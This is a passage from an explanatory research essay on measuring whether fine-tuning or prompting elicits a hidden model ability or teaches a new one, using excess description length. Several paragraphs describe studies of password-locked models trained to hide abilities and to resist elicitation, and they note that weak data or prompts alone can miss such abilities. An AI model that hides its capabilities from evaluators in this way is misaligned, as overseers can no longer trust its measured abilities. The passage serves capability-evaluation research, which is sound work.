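Some missing abilities take few bits to teach. Suppose a building got a new five-digit access code yesterday, and the task is to state the code in response to questions phrased in many ways. No model could have known the code. The answer in the first training example takes 16.6 bits to encode and, if the model learns the code from it, later answers take none. After n examples, EDL per example is 16.6/n, which falls steadily, the same pattern expected of a hidden ability.

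The shape of the curve therefore seems to depend on how many separate things the model has to learn, and a missing ability can be just one thing. Conversely, if a model knew 1,000 facts but needed a separate example to start using each one, its curve would presumably rise like the curve for 1,000 new facts.

A control model can help here, as BERT with random weights did for trained prompts. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge would learn the access code from about as many bits as a knowledgeable one. For the film reviews, a model that couldn't tell praise from criticism would need far more than 1 bit. The difference in bits between the two models is better evidence of prior knowledge than a low EDL in one alone. It resembles task complexity, which compares the shortest programs with and without the model.

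EDL also depends on training details unrelated to what the model knows. Training usually proceeds in batches, and the model codes the whole first batch before it learns anything. In the film review example, a batch size of 1 gives an EDL of 1 bit, while a batch size of 64 gives 64 bits. A lower learning rate can also raise EDL by making the loss fall more slowly. Differences of a few orders of magnitude are meaningful only if the training setup is the same, or if the researcher has tuned it to give a low EDL in each case.

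The order of the examples matters less if they are shuffled, because every order then has the same expected first-pass code length. But a single run's result can still vary a lot, especially with few examples, which is where the most interesting cases of elicitation occur. For example, the one example that settles which rule to use may come first or fiftieth. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends reporting this uncertainty, which researchers can estimate by repeating the training with different samples or orders.

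An ability can also stay hidden because the training data are poor. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, but demonstrations from a weaker model didn't restore full performance, no matter how many there were. Failing to elicit an ability with weak data therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

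The number of examples can be a misleading measure of how much information fine-tuning supplies, as it was in machine teaching. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions, recovering most of the hidden ability took a few hundred examples instead of one. But 300 of these answers contain at most 600 bits, as many as a single 600-token program at 1 bit per token. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole written responses are more informative than multiple-choice answers and harder to memorise.

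So far, the measure covers only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may provide only rewards, with no labels to encode. The measure would need a different definition before anyone could use it to judge whether this training elicits or teaches.

### Is there a sharp line?

In theory, the difference between eliciting and teaching can be entirely a matter of degree. An ideal learner starts with a probability for every rule it can represent and updates these probabilities after each label. If the correct rule determines every answer and starts with a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, encoding the labels with the learner's predictions takes at most b bits in total, however many labels there are. With b = 1, as for the film reviews, it seems natural to say that the example selected a rule the learner already had. With b = 10,000, it seems more natural to say that the examples taught the rule, but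 there is no threshold in between where selecting becomes teaching.

The same applies when one example appears to supply a rule. Suppose a model sees "cat" turned into "dbu" and then correctly shifts every letter of other words one place along the alphabet. It may have already known this cipher, or it may have worked out the rule from its knowledge of the alphabet. In the second case, the rule is new but built from parts the model already knew, and the ideal learner gives the rule a lower starting probability than one it had already learned.

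Real networks may still have fairly sharp transitions. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), earlier work found that language models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting weights. The paper studied small Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten different starting points for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly during training when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task, known as its attention patterns.

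A score can rise suddenly even if the number of bits needed falls gradually. Just before the rise, a model might already have most of the required structure and need only one more example to complete it. Measuring EDL at many points before and after the rise would show whether the model gradually becomes easier to teach. Researchers could also vary the length of the earlier multiplication lesson. If the bits needed for the target task fell smoothly as the lesson got longer, there would be little reason to look for an exact boundary between eliciting and teaching.

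### From fine-tuning to prompts

The same distinction applies to prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it show the ability, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively provide the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. Most prompts are somewhere in between. For example, a prompt with ten translated words shows the model what the task is, but also supplies those ten translations.

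For prompts made of examples, an evaluator can calculate something very close to EDL. The model predicts the first answer with no examples in the prompt, the second with one example, and so on. The evaluator adds up the bits needed for these answers, then subtracts the bits the model would need for the same number of new answers with all the examples in its prompt. This avoids the problems with batch size and learning rate, since the weights never change. The result still depends on the choice, order and formatting of the examples.

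Prompting and fine-tuning may give different results, even with the same model and examples. In *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), researchers hid abilities in models behind a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, with models designed to resist elicitation, only fine-tuning worked. Researchers who tried only prompts would have concluded that those models couldn't write the programs.

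Even if training 100 weights succeeds, a short prompt may not work. Changing a weight can affect the model in ways that no sequence of ordinary tokens can, and most users of commercial models can't change individual weights. When assessing what those users could do, a low EDL is a reason to search harder for a prompt, but it doesn't show how long the prompt would have to be. If a model's weights are public, the fine-tuning result matters directly, because anyone with suitable examples and enough computing power can repeat the training.
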